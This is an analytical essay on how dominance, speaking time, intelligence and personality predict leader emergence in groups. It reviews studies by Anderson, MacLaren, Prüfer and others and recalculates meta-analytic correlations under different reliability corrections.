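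Dominance and sociability are different parts of extraversion, and a person can have one without the other. A surgeon who hates small talk, for example, may run an operating theatre with complete authority. Dominance also differs from aggression. Assertive people tend to be less agreeable, but someone can insist on a plan without frightening anybody. Evolutionary psychologists, however, often use "dominance" to mean winning rank through fear. In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) call that dominant-aggressive behaviour, to distinguish it from the personality trait. Dominance is also different from holding power, since a timid person who inherits a company has plenty of power and very little dominance.

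The corrected correlation of .37 between dominance and leadership comes from 31 samples, in which the average raw correlation was .24. In a pair of people, the more dominant one ranks higher on leadership 58% of the time by the raw correlation and 62% by the corrected one. The 80% credibility interval runs from .11 to .63, which corresponds to 54% to 72% of pairs, so dominance seems to help almost everywhere, but much more in some settings than in others.

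This estimate from Judge, Bono and colleagues combines emergence and effectiveness, so it doesn't show how well dominance predicts emergence alone. They also counted need for power, the motive to have an effect on other people, as a form of dominance, although a person may badly want influence and still be hesitant in a meeting. In the 1986 meta-analysis, which had far less data, the corrected correlation between dominance and being seen as a leader was only about .13.

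### Giving answers without knowing more

Dominant people tend to lead groups, even though most theories of groups hold that nobody gains influence just by being forceful, because the other members want someone who is good at the task. To explain this, Anderson and Kilduff (2009) proposed in *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?* that groups do look for competence, but dominant people behave in ways that make them seem competent, whether or not they are.

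They tested the idea in two studies of students in groups of four. In the first, 68 students planned an imaginary environmental charity, and the best group won $400. TIME's *Competence* (2009) reports that every group was all male or all female, which kept differences between the sexes from affecting the results. Afterwards the members rated one another's influence and competence, and outside observers and research staff rated them from video recordings. All of the raters gave the people who spoke up most the highest ratings for qualities such as general intelligence, and tended to see the quieter members as conventional and uncreative.

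Planning a charity has no right answer, so the first study could not rule out that the outspoken members were more able. The second study therefore used mathematics problems from old versions of the GMAT, the admission test for business schools. One hundred students solved them, again in groups of four competing for $400. Beforehand, they had told the researchers, but not their teammates, their scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American university entrance test.

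Group members again rated dominant people as more competent than others, even when Anderson and Kilduff controlled for actual ability. Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* reports that the leaders' average SAT scores were the same as everyone else's. Dominant people differed from others in how readily they offered answers. Paton's *Survival of the loudest* (2009) reports that people in the top quarter on dominance gave answers 63% of the time and those in the bottom quarter 36%, though both sets were equally good at mathematics. According to TIME, people also earned credit for answering second or third, even if they were only agreeing with somebody else.

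In 94% of cases, the groups used the first answer anyone gave. This is the study's most quoted number, but it is easy to overinterpret. A group should usually accept the first answer if first answers are usually right, and students often call out an answer because they have just worked it out. It would be more informative to know how often groups accepted a first answer that was wrong. Still, taking the first answer gives influence to whoever is quickest to speak. In a group with one person from the top quarter on dominance and three from the bottom quarter, the dominant member would supply about 37% of the first answers instead of 25% if each person's chance of being first matched how often they gave answers, which is a clear advantage but well short of control over the group's answers.

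Anderson and Kilduff removed one problem with perceived intelligence, the bias of individual raters, by using a social relations analysis. In this method, which Kenny helped to develop, everyone in a group rates everyone else. The analysis separates the whole group's opinion of a person from a rater's general generosity and any special liking between two people, so one admirer's high ratings aren't mistaken for a reputation. The outside observers' agreement is weaker evidence of competence than it seems, because they watched the same confident behaviour and could also have mistaken it for competence.

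The study also included only 25 mathematics groups, and their members were students at a selective university, who probably differed less in mathematical ability than most people do. Ability would be much easier to see in groups whose members differed more. Because the researchers did not assign anyone to behave dominantly, they cannot rule out that something else about the dominant members impressed the others. An experiment could test this by secretly asking randomly chosen members to answer first.

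Dominant people may well believe their own answers, rather than faking confidence as the subtitle of TIME's article, "Is Your Boss Faking It?", suggests. The University of Kent's *Socially dominant individuals are more confident but not necessarily more competent* describes three later studies led by the psychologist Andrew Martin. Socially dominant men and women were more confident in their decisions than other participants but no more accurate. Sincere overconfidence would be harder for a group to detect than a bluff, since the speaker isn't hiding any doubts.

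These results help explain why perceived intelligence predicts leader emergence so much better than tested intelligence does. But looking competent probably isn't the only reason dominant people become leaders. Dominance has a raw correlation of .24 with emergence, and perceived intelligence correlates with emergence at .60. For perceived intelligence to account for all of dominance's effect, dominance would have to correlate with it at .40, which is higher than the correlation between test scores and perceived intelligence (about .30). That is possible, but dominant people also volunteer to lead and keep trying when others would give up, and either habit could make them leaders without making them seem more intelligent.

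### Whether hostility pays

A person may take charge by frightening others, and some bullies do succeed. Anderson and colleagues tested whether such people have an advantage in gaining power. They used personality questionnaires that students at American universities had filled in before starting their careers, and contacted the same people about 14 years later to find out how much power they had at work. Because the questionnaires came first, having power at work could not have influenced the answers.

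In the first study, 457 participants reported how much influence they had over important decisions, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they stood in their organisation's hierarchy. In the second study, of 214 other people, two to four coworkers of each participant also rated that person's influence. Both studies measured disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish.

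Disagreeableness had almost no relationship with later power. The standardised coefficient, which can be read much like a correlation, was .045 in the first study and .020 in the second. The 95% confidence interval in the first study reached .14, so a small advantage is possible, but even a coefficient of .14 would put the more disagreeable of two people ahead only 54% of the time. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than extremely disagreeable ones. The result was the same for men and women, in large and small organisations, and in combative and friendly workplaces.

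Extraversion, by contrast, predicted power at .25 and .24 in the two studies. This is notable because most studies of emergence record who made an impression on a group, while these two measured control over decisions and people many years later. Anderson and colleagues did not report a separate figure for trait dominance, so it is unclear how much of extraversion's advantage came from assertiveness and how much from sociability.

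In the second study, coworkers and the participants themselves also rated four kinds of workplace behaviour, which the table compares.

| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with earlier extraversion | Correlation with earlier disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-aggressive, such as intimidating others | .21 | .14 | .22 |
| Political, such as building alliances with influential people | .49 | .37 | −.09 |
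| Communal, such as caring about others' well-being | .36 | .21 | −.23 |
| Competent, such as being highly effective at the job | .45 | .28 | −.11 |

Extraverts did more of everything that went with power. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which went with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which went with having less. These two indirect effects, .114 and −.156, roughly cancelled out.

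Intimidation itself may therefore help people gain power, even though a disagreeable personality doesn't. Dividing .114 by the .22 that links disagreeableness to intimidation gives about .5, so among equally considerate people, those one standard deviation more intimidating had about half a standard deviation more power. The figure depends heavily on what the analyst holds constant. The same calculation gives only about .15 in the analysis of extraversion, which also controlled for political and competent behaviour. These links are also less secure than the result for personality, because behaviour and power were rated at the same time, and some participants may have become intimidating after they gained power. Participants also chose which coworkers to nominate, so a bully could have left out the victims.

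A disagreeable personality didn't hold people back either. Anderson and colleagues point out that if people gained power by doing good, callous and deceitful people should end up at the bottom, but they rose as often as anyone else. University grades didn't predict power. Among the 317 people with available grades, the coefficient was −.10, with a confidence interval that just included zero. However, grades are a weak substitute for tested intelligence (they correlated only .27 with SAT scores in this sample), and the participants had already got into selective universities. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this narrow range of competence may have hidden some of its effect.

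The results come from workplaces in one country. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the results are not directly about electoral politics, where power works differently, but he thought disagreeable politicians might also have trouble keeping the allies they need.

### When a group needs someone forceful

In Anderson and Kilduff's explanation, groups choose dominant leaders because they mistake confidence for ability. A review article, *Dominance meets competence* (2026), argues that groups may have good reason to choose such people, because dominance is itself a useful ability in some situations. It names three: when the group has to settle or prevent quarrels among its members, secure or defend resources, or face a threat from outside. For example, a stubborn, loud villager may be the right person to argue with a neighbouring village over water, even if they would be a poor choice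 to manage the accounts.

This departs from an older view that people gain rank by two separate routes. *A Dual Model of Leadership and Hierarchy* (2019) distinguishes leadership by prestige, in which others respect a person's skill, from leadership by dominance, and holds that the two have different functions and histories. The 2026 article replaces both routes with one, competence, and says that followers judge dominance by what it can do for them.

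According to *Rebels with a cause?*, people usually dislike dominant individuals and are reluctant to grant them influence, but prefer them more during economic uncertainty and competition between groups. *Risk-taking influences perceived dominance, prestige, and leadership endorsement in Japanese adults* cites research finding that people endorsed dominant leaders because they expected them to make everyone contribute, for instance by punishing free-riders, and to defeat rival groups. These expectations could be wrong. Anderson and Kilduff's students overrated how well forceful people did mathematics, and followers might similarly overrate how well such people handle an enemy.

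The wide credibility interval for dominance could mean that its value changes with the situation, or that some groups are better than others at telling confidence from competence. The differences between settings in the 2002 meta-analysis fit poorly with the 2026 account. Extraversion predicted leadership less well in government and the military than among students, even though the military's purpose is to deal with outside threats. This comparison is only suggestive, because it concerns extraversion rather than dominance, and most officers in such studies were probably not at war when someone rated them.

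The mathematics groups also don't fit that explanation well. Intimidation doesn't help solve GMAT problems, even when groups are competing for money, as these were, and might seem to need a dominant leader. Members also rated dominant people as better at mathematics, not just at running a team. In that experiment, at least, dominant people did give a false impression of ability.

A better test would separately vary the group's situation and what members know about each other's ability. Researchers could have some groups solve problems quietly and others bargain against a hostile rival, and tell half the groups of each kind how good every member was at the task. If dominant people lead because they seem able, they should lose most of their advantage in both situations once the others know the scores. If they lead because forcefulness is useful, they should keep their advantage in the bargaining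 groups even when the scores are known, and have little advantage in the quiet ones. The researchers would also have to record how much each group won, because a group that chooses a forceful bargainer might get a worse deal, which would be the same kind of mistake as trusting a confident but bad mathematician.

If groups accurately judged how useful a person's dominance was, equally effective forcefulness should earn a woman as much influence as a man. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Dominance benefits men and prestige benefits women in social influence*, reports on a study in which dominance helped men and prestige helped women, but these effects evened out over time. That looks more like a stereotype weakening as people get to know each other than accurate judgement from the start, unless the men's forcefulness really did achieve more at first.

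## Talking time, attempts to lead and who is followed

The dominant students in Anderson and Kilduff's mathematics groups offered answers more often than the others without knowing more. Some psychologists have gone further and argued for the babble hypothesis, which MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the babble hypothesis*, describe as the suggestion that "only the quantity of speaking, not its quality, determines leader emergence".

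A weaker claim than the babble hypothesis is that the amount a person says has some effect of its own. Suppose two members of a committee each talk for ten minutes, one about the budget and the other about nothing in particular. The babble hypothesis, as stated, predicts that the committee is equally likely to treat either of them as its leader. The weaker claim predicts only that if both had made sensible points, the one who talked longer would have had an advantage. Most of the evidence concerns the weaker claim, because talking time is easier to measure than the quality of what people say.

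Few researchers dispute that people who talk more are more likely to emerge as leaders. *ML-SPEAK* (2024), a study that used machine learning to predict who speaks next in a conversation, calls frequent speech one of the most consistent predictors of leader emergence, citing reviews from 1979 and 1989. It also cites evidence that dominant people talk for longer, and that in mixed-sex pairs men talk more than women even when the woman is more dominant. According to Dolan's *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders* (2021), researchers found the correlation while trying to measure the quality of leadership, because their early measures depended heavily on how long each person had spoken.

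### Making people talk more

Bavelas and colleagues (1965) tested whether talking makes people leaders or leaders just talk more by changing how much people talked. They had groups hold a discussion and rank their members on leadership, then picked someone in each group who had said little and ranked low. In the next discussion, they used a green light to reward that person for speaking and red lights to discourage the others. The quiet members talked more, and their groups then ranked them higher on leadership.

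However, besides changing how much people talked, the lights signalled to the quiet person that their contributions were helpful and to the others that theirs were not. This may have made the quiet person more confident and the others less willing to object, and either change could have raised the quiet person's ranking.

Sorrentino and Boutillier (1975) planted an accomplice in each group and separately varied how much he talked and how good his contributions were. Group members rated his leadership mainly by how much he talked. This result is the best experimental support for the babble hypothesis as stated, but the quality of his contributions affected how competent and influential he seemed. If a leader is the person whose ideas the group adopts, those ratings of influence count against the hypothesis.

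MacLaren and colleagues object that experiments of this kind limited what participants could say to one another, their access to reliable information, or both. People who can't check whether suggestions are good have little to judge by except how often each person makes them. Studies of more natural discussions did not always account for members' traits and roles. A clever person, for example, might talk a lot but become leader for some other reason.

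### Seventy minutes of a computer game

To avoid both problems, MacLaren and colleagues let groups talk freely but measured much more about each member. They recorded 256 students in 33 groups of four to ten people. Each group played one of two computer simulations, a military game called BCT Commander or a business game called CleanStart, with 10 minutes to plan and 60 minutes to play. One member, chosen at random, operated the controls, so the others had to influence the game by talking. After the planning and again after the game, everyone nominated one to five people who had emerged as leaders.

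Students who spoke for longer received more nominations, even when the researchers controlled for cognitive ability, personality, gender, previous knowledge of the game and whether the student was the operator. MacLaren (2021), in *Speaking Time and Leadership*, says decades of research have found that speaking time better predicts who will be viewed as a leader than intelligence or knowledge of the subject does.

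The result supports the weaker claim but cannot show that quality is irrelevant, because a test score is only a rough guide to whether someone's remarks about a battle plan were any good. MacLaren acknowledged to Dolan that researchers may not yet have found the best way to measure the content of speech. Speaking time might also be a proxy for something that accompanies it, such as posture, body language or changes in vocal pitch.

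Men received about one extra vote for being men, and the difference was larger for whoever got the most votes. The groups averaged just under eight people, so one extra vote was a considerable advantage when a typical member could get at most about seven from the others. MacLaren found no strong connection between this bias and any observable sign that the men had contributed better.

### Whether the group hands over the floor

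A group may also let someone talk because it already defers to that person. If the other members assume that a tall, older student knows what he is doing, they will ask him questions and fall silent when he answers. He then speaks for many minutes, but those minutes are partly a result of his standing. A simple model of the votes shows the problem:

votes = a + b × speaking time + effects of the measured traits + everything else

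Here b is the number of extra votes each extra minute of speech brings. Early deference is part of "everything else". If it also increases speaking time, the estimate of b will include some of the effect of deference and be too high.

MacLaren and colleagues dealt with this in two stages. They first predicted how much each person talked from something that affects talking but has no other influence on the votes. They then related the votes to these predictions instead of to the actual speaking times. For example, if a few randomly selected members have sore throats, speak for four minutes less than the others and get one vote fewer, each minute of talking adds a quarter of a vote. Deference can't explain the difference, because it didn't affect who had a sore throat.

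Speaking time still had an effect after the correction for early deference. But most things that make people talk also affect how others see them in other ways. The person operating the game may talk more because she is reading out what is on the screen, but the others may also see her as the leader because she controls the game. Extraverts talk more, and may also look more at ease. The correction works only if whatever is used to predict talking has no such separate effect on how others see the speaker, and researchers have to assume much of this rather than test it.

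In *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams*, the amount people spoke was the best predictor of whom others saw as the leader, and speech in the first fifth of a session mattered most. A person's share of the talk correlated with emergence as leader at about .44 in the first fifth and about .30 in the third and fourth fifths. Emergent leaders started the conversation but did not go on to dominate it. If they talked only because the others had come to defer to them, we would expect the correlation to grow during the session.

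The researchers also assigned some people to be leaders, and those people spoke no more than others in any part of the session. That makes it a little less likely that leaders talk more because others defer to them, although a group may not defer much to a leader it did not choose.

Wanting to lead could produce both the talking and the votes. In *Social bonding in groups of humans selectively increases inter-status information exchange*, 176 groups of three elected a leader within four minutes. The person elected had generally said more than the other two. Judging by the size of the difference, this happened in about 73% of groups, assuming the differences followed a normal curve. Leaders also opened the discussion 40% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. But they had wanted the position much more than the others had. Someone who wants to lead may talk a lot, volunteer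 and look pleased when others suggest them, and researchers who counted only minutes of talking would attribute the effect of all these behaviours to talking.

### Climbing Everest over Zoom

In *Signaling with babble?*, Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues repeated the test with a different task and asked how the effect works. LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) describes the procedure. The researchers put 198 students into 38 teams, which met over Zoom and tried to get climbers to the top of Mount Everest in a simulation. Each member had a randomly assigned role and information that nobody else had, such as weather forecasts or details of the climbers' health. The researchers used recordings to measure the proportion of time each person spoke. Afterwards, the members ranked one another on leadership and estimated how much each had talked.

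People who spoke more were more likely to emerge as leaders. Their teammates could readily tell who had talked most, and those impressions also predicted who emerged. Recordings of how much people talked are better evidence than the impressions, because they avoid the bias of having the same people judge both who talked most and who led.

LSU concludes that speaking more caused others to see the speaker as a leader. But the researchers randomised roles, not speaking time, so this conclusion depends on statistical corrections, as in the study by MacLaren and colleagues. The task also gives groups a sensible reason to follow talkative members. Each member holds different information, so someone who talks more will usually have shared more of it. A team that follows the person with the weather forecast is responding to useful information rather than to the amount of talk.

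How steadily people spoke was not related to the rankings in the same way as how much they spoke. Michael Johnson, one of the researchers, says the design could not show whether the pattern of speech affected the rankings, and that future experiments will have to compare steady speakers with people who talk in bursts.

Unlike MacLaren and colleagues, Loignon and colleagues found that gender had little effect on who emerged as leader once they took speaking time into account. With only 38 teams, they could have missed a moderate bias, and holding the meetings by video call and assigning expertise at random may have reduced any bias. They also suggest that some of the bias arises in how people interpret a man's or a woman's talking, so men and women who speak for the same amount of time might not always get equal credit.

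LSU's article recommends that people in meetings with a "Chatty Charlie", the researchers' name for a dominating speaker, speak up more to dilute the effect. This may help the quieter members' standing, but MacLaren warns against taking such advice to extremes, because groups in which a few people do most of the talking tend to perform worse.

Writing a lot can have a similar effect to talking a lot. *Follow the Leader* (2022) examined open-source software projects, whose members communicate largely in writing, and found that the amount of text a developer posted had the strongest association with becoming a leader. The paper reports a 95% higher chance of becoming a leader at any given time for each 1% more text, which can't be literally right, because doubling the text would then multiply the chance by more than a billion billion. The figure probably refers to one unit on a logarithmic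 scale, or about 2.7 times as much text. Content mattered too, since developers whose messages were more inspirational were more likely to become leaders, even allowing for the quantity and quality of their technical work. That contradicts the babble hypothesis as stated, although a rise of one standard deviation in all the measures of inspirational language went with only a 3.5% higher chance.

### Proposals and votes

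A person may talk because they are trying to lead, but an attempt to lead can fail. If a group adopts five of one member's ten suggestions and five of another's six, the two have had equal influence, but a questionnaire about who led might well favour the first. Prüfer cites a 2008 study in which groups came to see narcissistic students as leaders but did not adopt their opinions.

Prüfer took the idea of separating attempts to lead from success partly from research on baboons. In the morning, one baboon moves away from the sleeping site. If enough of the others follow, the group sets off. If too few do, the first baboon comes back and waits for another attempt.

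In Prüfer's first study, groups of four answered 15 estimation questions, each with four possible answers. Anyone who wanted to answer raised a hand, went to the screen, proposed an answer and explained it. The other three then held up a green card to accept the answer or a red card to reject it, and two green cards made it the group's decision. The second study used 12 questions about survival in the wilderness, with three possible answers each, and let the groups discuss every proposal before voting. Prüfer had pretested the questions to check that people would not usually recognise the right answer when they heard it. She counted each person's proposals as attempts to lead and measured their success by the share of proposals the group accepted.

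After the task, the members also rated one another and themselves on a standard questionnaire about who had seemed like a leader. The table gives correlations averaged over the two studies.

| Characteristic | Number of proposals | Share of proposals accepted | Rating as a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested intelligence | .14 | .13 | .18 |
| Extraversion | .13 | −.03 | .31 |
| Dominance | .17 | .01 | .34 |
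| Own estimate of ability at the task | .23 | .02 | .25 |

More intelligent people made more proposals, and each proposal was more likely to succeed. People who were extraverted, dominant or confident in their ability at the task also made more proposals, but each one was no more likely to succeed. This confidence was only weakly correlated with intelligence (.08).

Prüfer also analysed all the characteristics together to separate their effects. In the estimation study, a member one standard deviation above the group average in intelligence made about 28% of the proposals instead of 25%, and extraversion had an effect of the same size. The same difference in intelligence raised a proposal's chance of acceptance from about 71% to 75%. This estimate allows for the accuracy of each person's answers, so the more intelligent members may have given better explanations as well as better answers.

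The contrast between intelligence and extraversion is less certain than it looks. Neither trait clearly predicted proposals when Prüfer analysed the wilderness study separately. The margin of error for the link between extraversion and acceptance is also wide, running from 17% lower odds to 18% higher, while the estimated advantage for intelligence is 23%. Extraverts could therefore have had a small advantage in getting their proposals accepted that these studies couldn't detect.

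The payments in the estimation study also made acceptance an insensitive measure. A group earned €1 for accepting a right answer and €0.25 for rejecting a wrong one. If p is the chance that the answer is right, accepting earns €p on average and rejecting earns €0.25 × (1 − p), so accepting is better whenever p is above 20%. With four possible answers, even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right. A group that understood this would have accepted nearly every proposal, whoever made it. Across both studies, groups accepted 77% of proposals, which left little room for any trait to affect success.

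### What ratings of leadership pick up

Members of Prüfer's groups seem to have based their ratings of one another's leadership much more on how many proposals a person made than on how often the group accepted them. The ratings correlated at .72 with the number of proposals and at .24 with the share accepted. If two members were picked at random, the one who made more proposals would have the higher rating 76% of the time, and the one with the larger share accepted would have it 58% of the time.

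Members gave this credit for fairly small differences in activity. In the estimation study, the most active person in a group made 6.4 of the 15 proposals on average. If chance alone had decided who answered each question, the most active person would still have made 5.8. Politeness may have evened out the numbers, since people who have just answered often let someone else go next. Even so, some of those who looked like leaders had probably gone up to the screen once or twice more than the rest by chance.

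The number of proposals explains only part of why extraverts got high ratings. Multiplying its correlation with extraversion (.13) by its correlation with the ratings (.72) gives .09, less than a third of the .31 correlation between extraversion and the ratings. For intelligence, the same calculation gives .10 of a .18 correlation. Extraverts may have talked more, which the count of proposals doesn't measure, or sounded more like leaders when they spoke. They may also have rated themselves generously, and each person's own rating made up a quarter of their score.

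Intelligence and extraversion had nearly the same correlations with leadership ratings in these groups as in the meta-analyses, which found an average of .19 for tested intelligence before correction and .33 for extraversion after correction. The pooled correlations may therefore reflect a similar mixture of attempts to lead, success in leading and impressions. If so, much of extraversion's correlation comes from being willing to speak and looking like a leader, while the smaller correlation for intelligence comes partly from influence over what the group decides.

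Prüfer also counted each person's accepted proposals, which depend on both how often they made proposals and how often those succeeded. Intelligence predicted this count slightly better than extraversion did. Each standard deviation of intelligence raised the odds that a person would make a successful proposal on a given question by 23%, compared with 16% for extraversion. The comparison is somewhat biased towards intelligence, because the analysis controlled for dominance and other traits that overlap with extraversion. Even so, the result differs greatly from the ratings, in which extraversion was well ahead. A researcher who had only the questionnaires would have concluded that these groups were following their extraverts, but the extraverts' proposals were no more likely than anyone else's to win the vote.

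## Comparing intelligence and personality on equal terms

In Prüfer's groups, ratings of leadership correlated .31 with extraversion and .18 with tested intelligence. The two large meta-analyses also show a higher correlation for extraversion, but part of the gap arises because the analysts used different collections of studies and corrected the results in different ways. Summaries of the field often conclude that personality matters more than intelligence for becoming a leader, as did the headline of the University of Florida's press release on the 2004 meta-analysis.

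### The same correction for both traits

People usually compare the corrected correlation between extraversion and leadership in the 2002 meta-analysis, .31, with the corrected correlation for tested intelligence in the 2004 one, .21. Both figures combine leadership emergence and effectiveness. The uncorrected averages are closer, at .22 and .17. Correction doubled the gap, mainly because the leadership ratings typically had a reliability of about .60 in the 2002 analysis and .77 in the 2004 one, and correction raises a correlation more when reliability is lower.

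Using one reliability for both removes this difference. The reliability of the trait measures also enters the formula. It was .88 for the intelligence tests, and the published .31 implies about .84 for the extraversion questionnaires. If the reliability of the leadership ratings is .77 in both cases, the results are:

extraversion: .22 / √(.84 × .77) = .27

intelligence: .17 / √(.88 × .77) = .21

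| Reliability of the leadership ratings | Extraversion | Tested intelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (raw averages) | .22 | .17 | .05 |
| As published (about .60 and .77) | .31 | .21 | .10 |
| .77 for both | .27 | .21 | .06 |
| .60 for both | .31 | .23 | .08 |

The last two rows are recalculated from the published averages and appear in neither meta-analysis. In these rows, extraversion's lead over intelligence is smaller. With .77 for both, the more extraverted of two people ranks higher on leadership 59% of the time, and the more intelligent of two people 57%.

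The two reliabilities may differ because the studies used different numbers of raters. Averaging raters' judgements makes them more reliable. If one rater's reliability is .60, for example, the average of two such raters has a reliability of .75. If the intelligence studies typically used about twice as many raters per person as the personality studies, both published corrections could be right, and the gap really would be .10. Even if the corrections are wrong, fixing them is unlikely to put intelligence ahead. For intelligence to tie with extraversion, the reliabilities of the trait and leadership measures, multiplied together, would have to be about 40% lower in the intelligence studies than in the extraversion studies. In the published values, that product is higher in the intelligence studies.

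For emergence alone, the published correlations of .33 for extraversion and .25 for intelligence are already more comparable. Correction raised the correlation for intelligence from .19 to .25, nearly as large a proportional increase as the one for extraversion, from .22 to .31. With a reliability of .60, the correlation for intelligence would be .26, still lower than that for extraversion.

### One trait against five

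Comparing the .53 for personality with the .25 for intelligence is more lopsided, because the .53 is the multiple correlation of all five broad traits with emergence, while the .25 is for a single predictor. Individually, the five traits have an average correlation of .24 with emergence, ignoring the minus sign for neuroticism. Intelligence therefore predicts emergence about as well as the average personality trait. It is a weaker predictor than extraversion and conscientiousness, about as strong as openness and neuroticism, and much stronger than agreeableness.

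The figure of .53 is useful to an employer who can give applicants only one test. That employer might reasonably choose a personality questionnaire, since a single questionnaire usually measures all five traits. Splitting an intelligence test into verbal, numerical and spatial parts would not give it the same advantage, because people who do well on one part tend to do well on the others. But the figure doesn't show that any one feature of personality matters twice as much as intelligence.

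An employer could also use both tests, and would gain by it, because intelligence overlaps very little with personality. In DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011), in *Trait and Behavioral Theories of Leadership*, a table of pooled correlations puts intelligence at .22 with openness, .09 with emotional stability, and between −.04 and .02 with the other three traits. If it overlapped with none of them, adding it to the five would raise the multiple correlation from .53 to

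√(.53² + .25²) = .59

The overlap with openness makes the true gain a little smaller. If all six traits were used together to predict leader emergence, these correlations would give intelligence the third-largest weight, after conscientiousness and extraversion.

### Both kinds of trait in one analysis

In *Individual differences in leadership emergence*, Ilies, Gerhardt and Le (2004) analyzed intelligence and personality together to estimate how much genetic differences affect who becomes a leader through these traits. They combined the results of the two meta-analyses with estimates of each trait's heritability, the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences. They concluded that genetic effects through intelligence and the Big Five explain about 17% of the variance in leader emergence.

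That total does not show how much each trait contributes, but the logic of the method allows a rough estimate. For one trait on its own, the genetic contribution is its heritability multiplied by its squared correlation with emergence. Twin studies put the heritability of extraversion at about .6 after correction for measurement error, so extraversion would contribute .6 × .33², or about 7% of the variance. The heritability of intelligence in adults is usually estimated at .6 to .8, which gives 4% to 5%. These figures are slightly too high because they ignore the overlap between traits. Extraversion still contributes more than intelligence, but the gap is smaller than the one between their squared correlations (11% against 6%) because intelligence is probably more heritable.

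Ilies and colleagues call their 17% a lower bound, since height, attractiveness and other inherited characteristics probably affect emergence too. In the twin study *The heritability of emergent leadership* (2012), genetic differences accounted for about 44% of the variance among women and 37% among men, so intelligence and the Big Five together would cover roughly two-fifths of the genetic influence. This comparison is rough because the twins described their own leadership, whereas the 2002 meta-analysis had deliberately excluded such self-reports.

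The 2002 and 2004 meta-analyses drew on different mixtures of students, managers and officers. Extraversion predicts leadership best among students, so including more student studies would make it look stronger. Ensari and colleagues avoided this problem by using only leaderless group discussions, which gave them 196 correlations from similar settings. They singled out extraversion, but not intelligence, as a predictor, which supports the usual ranking for groups of strangers. Their result is less informative about other settings, since leaderless discussions give talkative people an unusually good opportunity to lead.

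In 2011, DeRue and colleagues found that seven characteristics (gender, intelligence and the Big Five) together explained 22% of the variance in leaders' overall effectiveness. They divided this explained variance among the characteristics using relative weights, a method for predictors that overlap. Extraversion accounted for 35.1% of it, conscientiousness for 27.0% and intelligence for only 8.2%, so extraversion appeared to be more than four times as important as intelligence.

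Most of that advantage came from the correlations that went into the calculation. DeRue and colleagues entered extraversion at .31 and intelligence at .15. The squares of those numbers have a ratio of 4.3, the same as the final weights. But .31 appears to be the 2002 correlation with emergence and effectiveness combined, while .15 is for effectiveness alone. The 2002 correlation between extraversion and effectiveness was .24. Agreeableness has the same mismatch. They entered it at .08, but its 2002 correlation with effectiveness was .21.

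Using .24 for extraversion lowers the ratio of the squares from 4.3 to 2.6. The two numbers are also based on different reliabilities for the leadership ratings. Using a reliability of .60 for intelligence too raises its value from .15 to .17 and lowers the ratio to 2. Extraversion still predicts effectiveness better than intelligence does, but the ratio is about half what the published weights suggest.

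The input table also seems to contain a copying error. Its correlations of conscientiousness with extraversion and openness are identical to those of intelligence with the same two traits, as are the numbers of studies and people. If this is an error, the weights for conscientiousness and openness are less trustworthy than the others.

Their results for group performance rest on very little evidence. They found a correlation of .04 between intelligence and group performance, from six studies with 291 people, and a correlation of zero for extraversion, from three studies with 135. They had only one study of emotional stability, with 50 people. The 2004 meta-analysis found a corrected correlation of .33 between intelligence and group performance in 14 samples. Either set of studies could be unrepresentative, and neither supports a claim that extraversion improves group performance more than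 intelligence does.

DeRue and colleagues also estimated how much of each trait's influence on effectiveness works through what leaders do. Practically all of intelligence's influence did, about two-thirds of it through laissez-faire leadership, in which a leader avoids decisions and leaves the group to itself. More intelligent leaders were less often passive in this way. More than half of extraversion's influence did not work through any of the behaviours they measured. When they analysed traits and behaviours together, the share for intelligence fell to 1.2% and that for extraversion to 7.0%. These shares understate both traits, especially intelligence, because holding behaviour constant removes the influence that traits have through behaviour. The link between intelligence and laissez-faire leadership came from only two studies, with 371 people.

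*Great man or great myth* covers a wider range of leader characteristics, 25 in all. The traits that consistently predicted effectiveness were dominance, energy, achievement motivation, self-confidence, honesty, creativity and charisma. Intelligence, extraversion and conscientiousness are all missing from that list, so it is not evidence that the Big Five predict effectiveness better than intelligence does. Skills that people can learn, such as speaking and solving problems, predicted effectiveness about as well as traits did, with an average correlation of .26 for skills and .27 for traits.

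### Whether disagreement between raters is error

Some disputes about these estimates affect both traits alike. In 2000, Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon objected to the usual way of correcting ratings of job performance, which treats all disagreement between raters as random error. They pointed out that raters may disagree because they see different parts of a person's work or care about different things. If so, the ratings contain less error than the correction assumes, and the corrected correlations are too high. Frank Schmidt and two colleagues replied that the aim is to measure a person's performance rather than one supervisor's view of it, so anything peculiar to a single rater should count as error.

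Murphy and DeShon's objection is more persuasive for leader emergence than for job performance. Suppose three members of a group look to Ann for direction and two look to Ben. None of the five is mistaken, because leader emergence consists of people treating someone as a leader, and this group is divided. Researchers can still treat the division as noise if they want to know whom the group as a whole follows, but they shouldn't if they want to know why each member follows the person they do.

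Even so, the dispute barely affects the ranking. If none of the disagreement among raters were error, only the trait measures would need correcting, and the correlations with leadership would be .24 for extraversion and .18 for intelligence. Correcting for error in the leadership ratings as well would keep extraversion ahead if the correction used the same reliability for both traits, because it would multiply both correlations by the same number.

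The assumed reliability of the ratings can change the words people use to describe the results. Amari describes benchmarks that two other researchers derived from more than 700 pooled correlations in research on individual differences. They proposed calling .10 small, .20 moderate and .30 large, and found that fewer than 3% of the correlations reached .50. By this standard, extraversion is large under one reliability assumption (.31) and moderate under the other (.27), while intelligence is moderate under both.

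### Range restriction could produce a tie

The correction for range restriction has more effect on the comparison, because the 2004 analysis applied it to intelligence, while the published .31 for extraversion does not include it. It raised the correlation for intelligence from .21 to .27. With a reliability of .77 for both sets of leadership ratings, the correlation for extraversion is also .27. With a reliability of .60, the correlations are .30 for intelligence, with the same range correction, and .31 for extraversion. The same calculation for emergence gives .33 for both traits.

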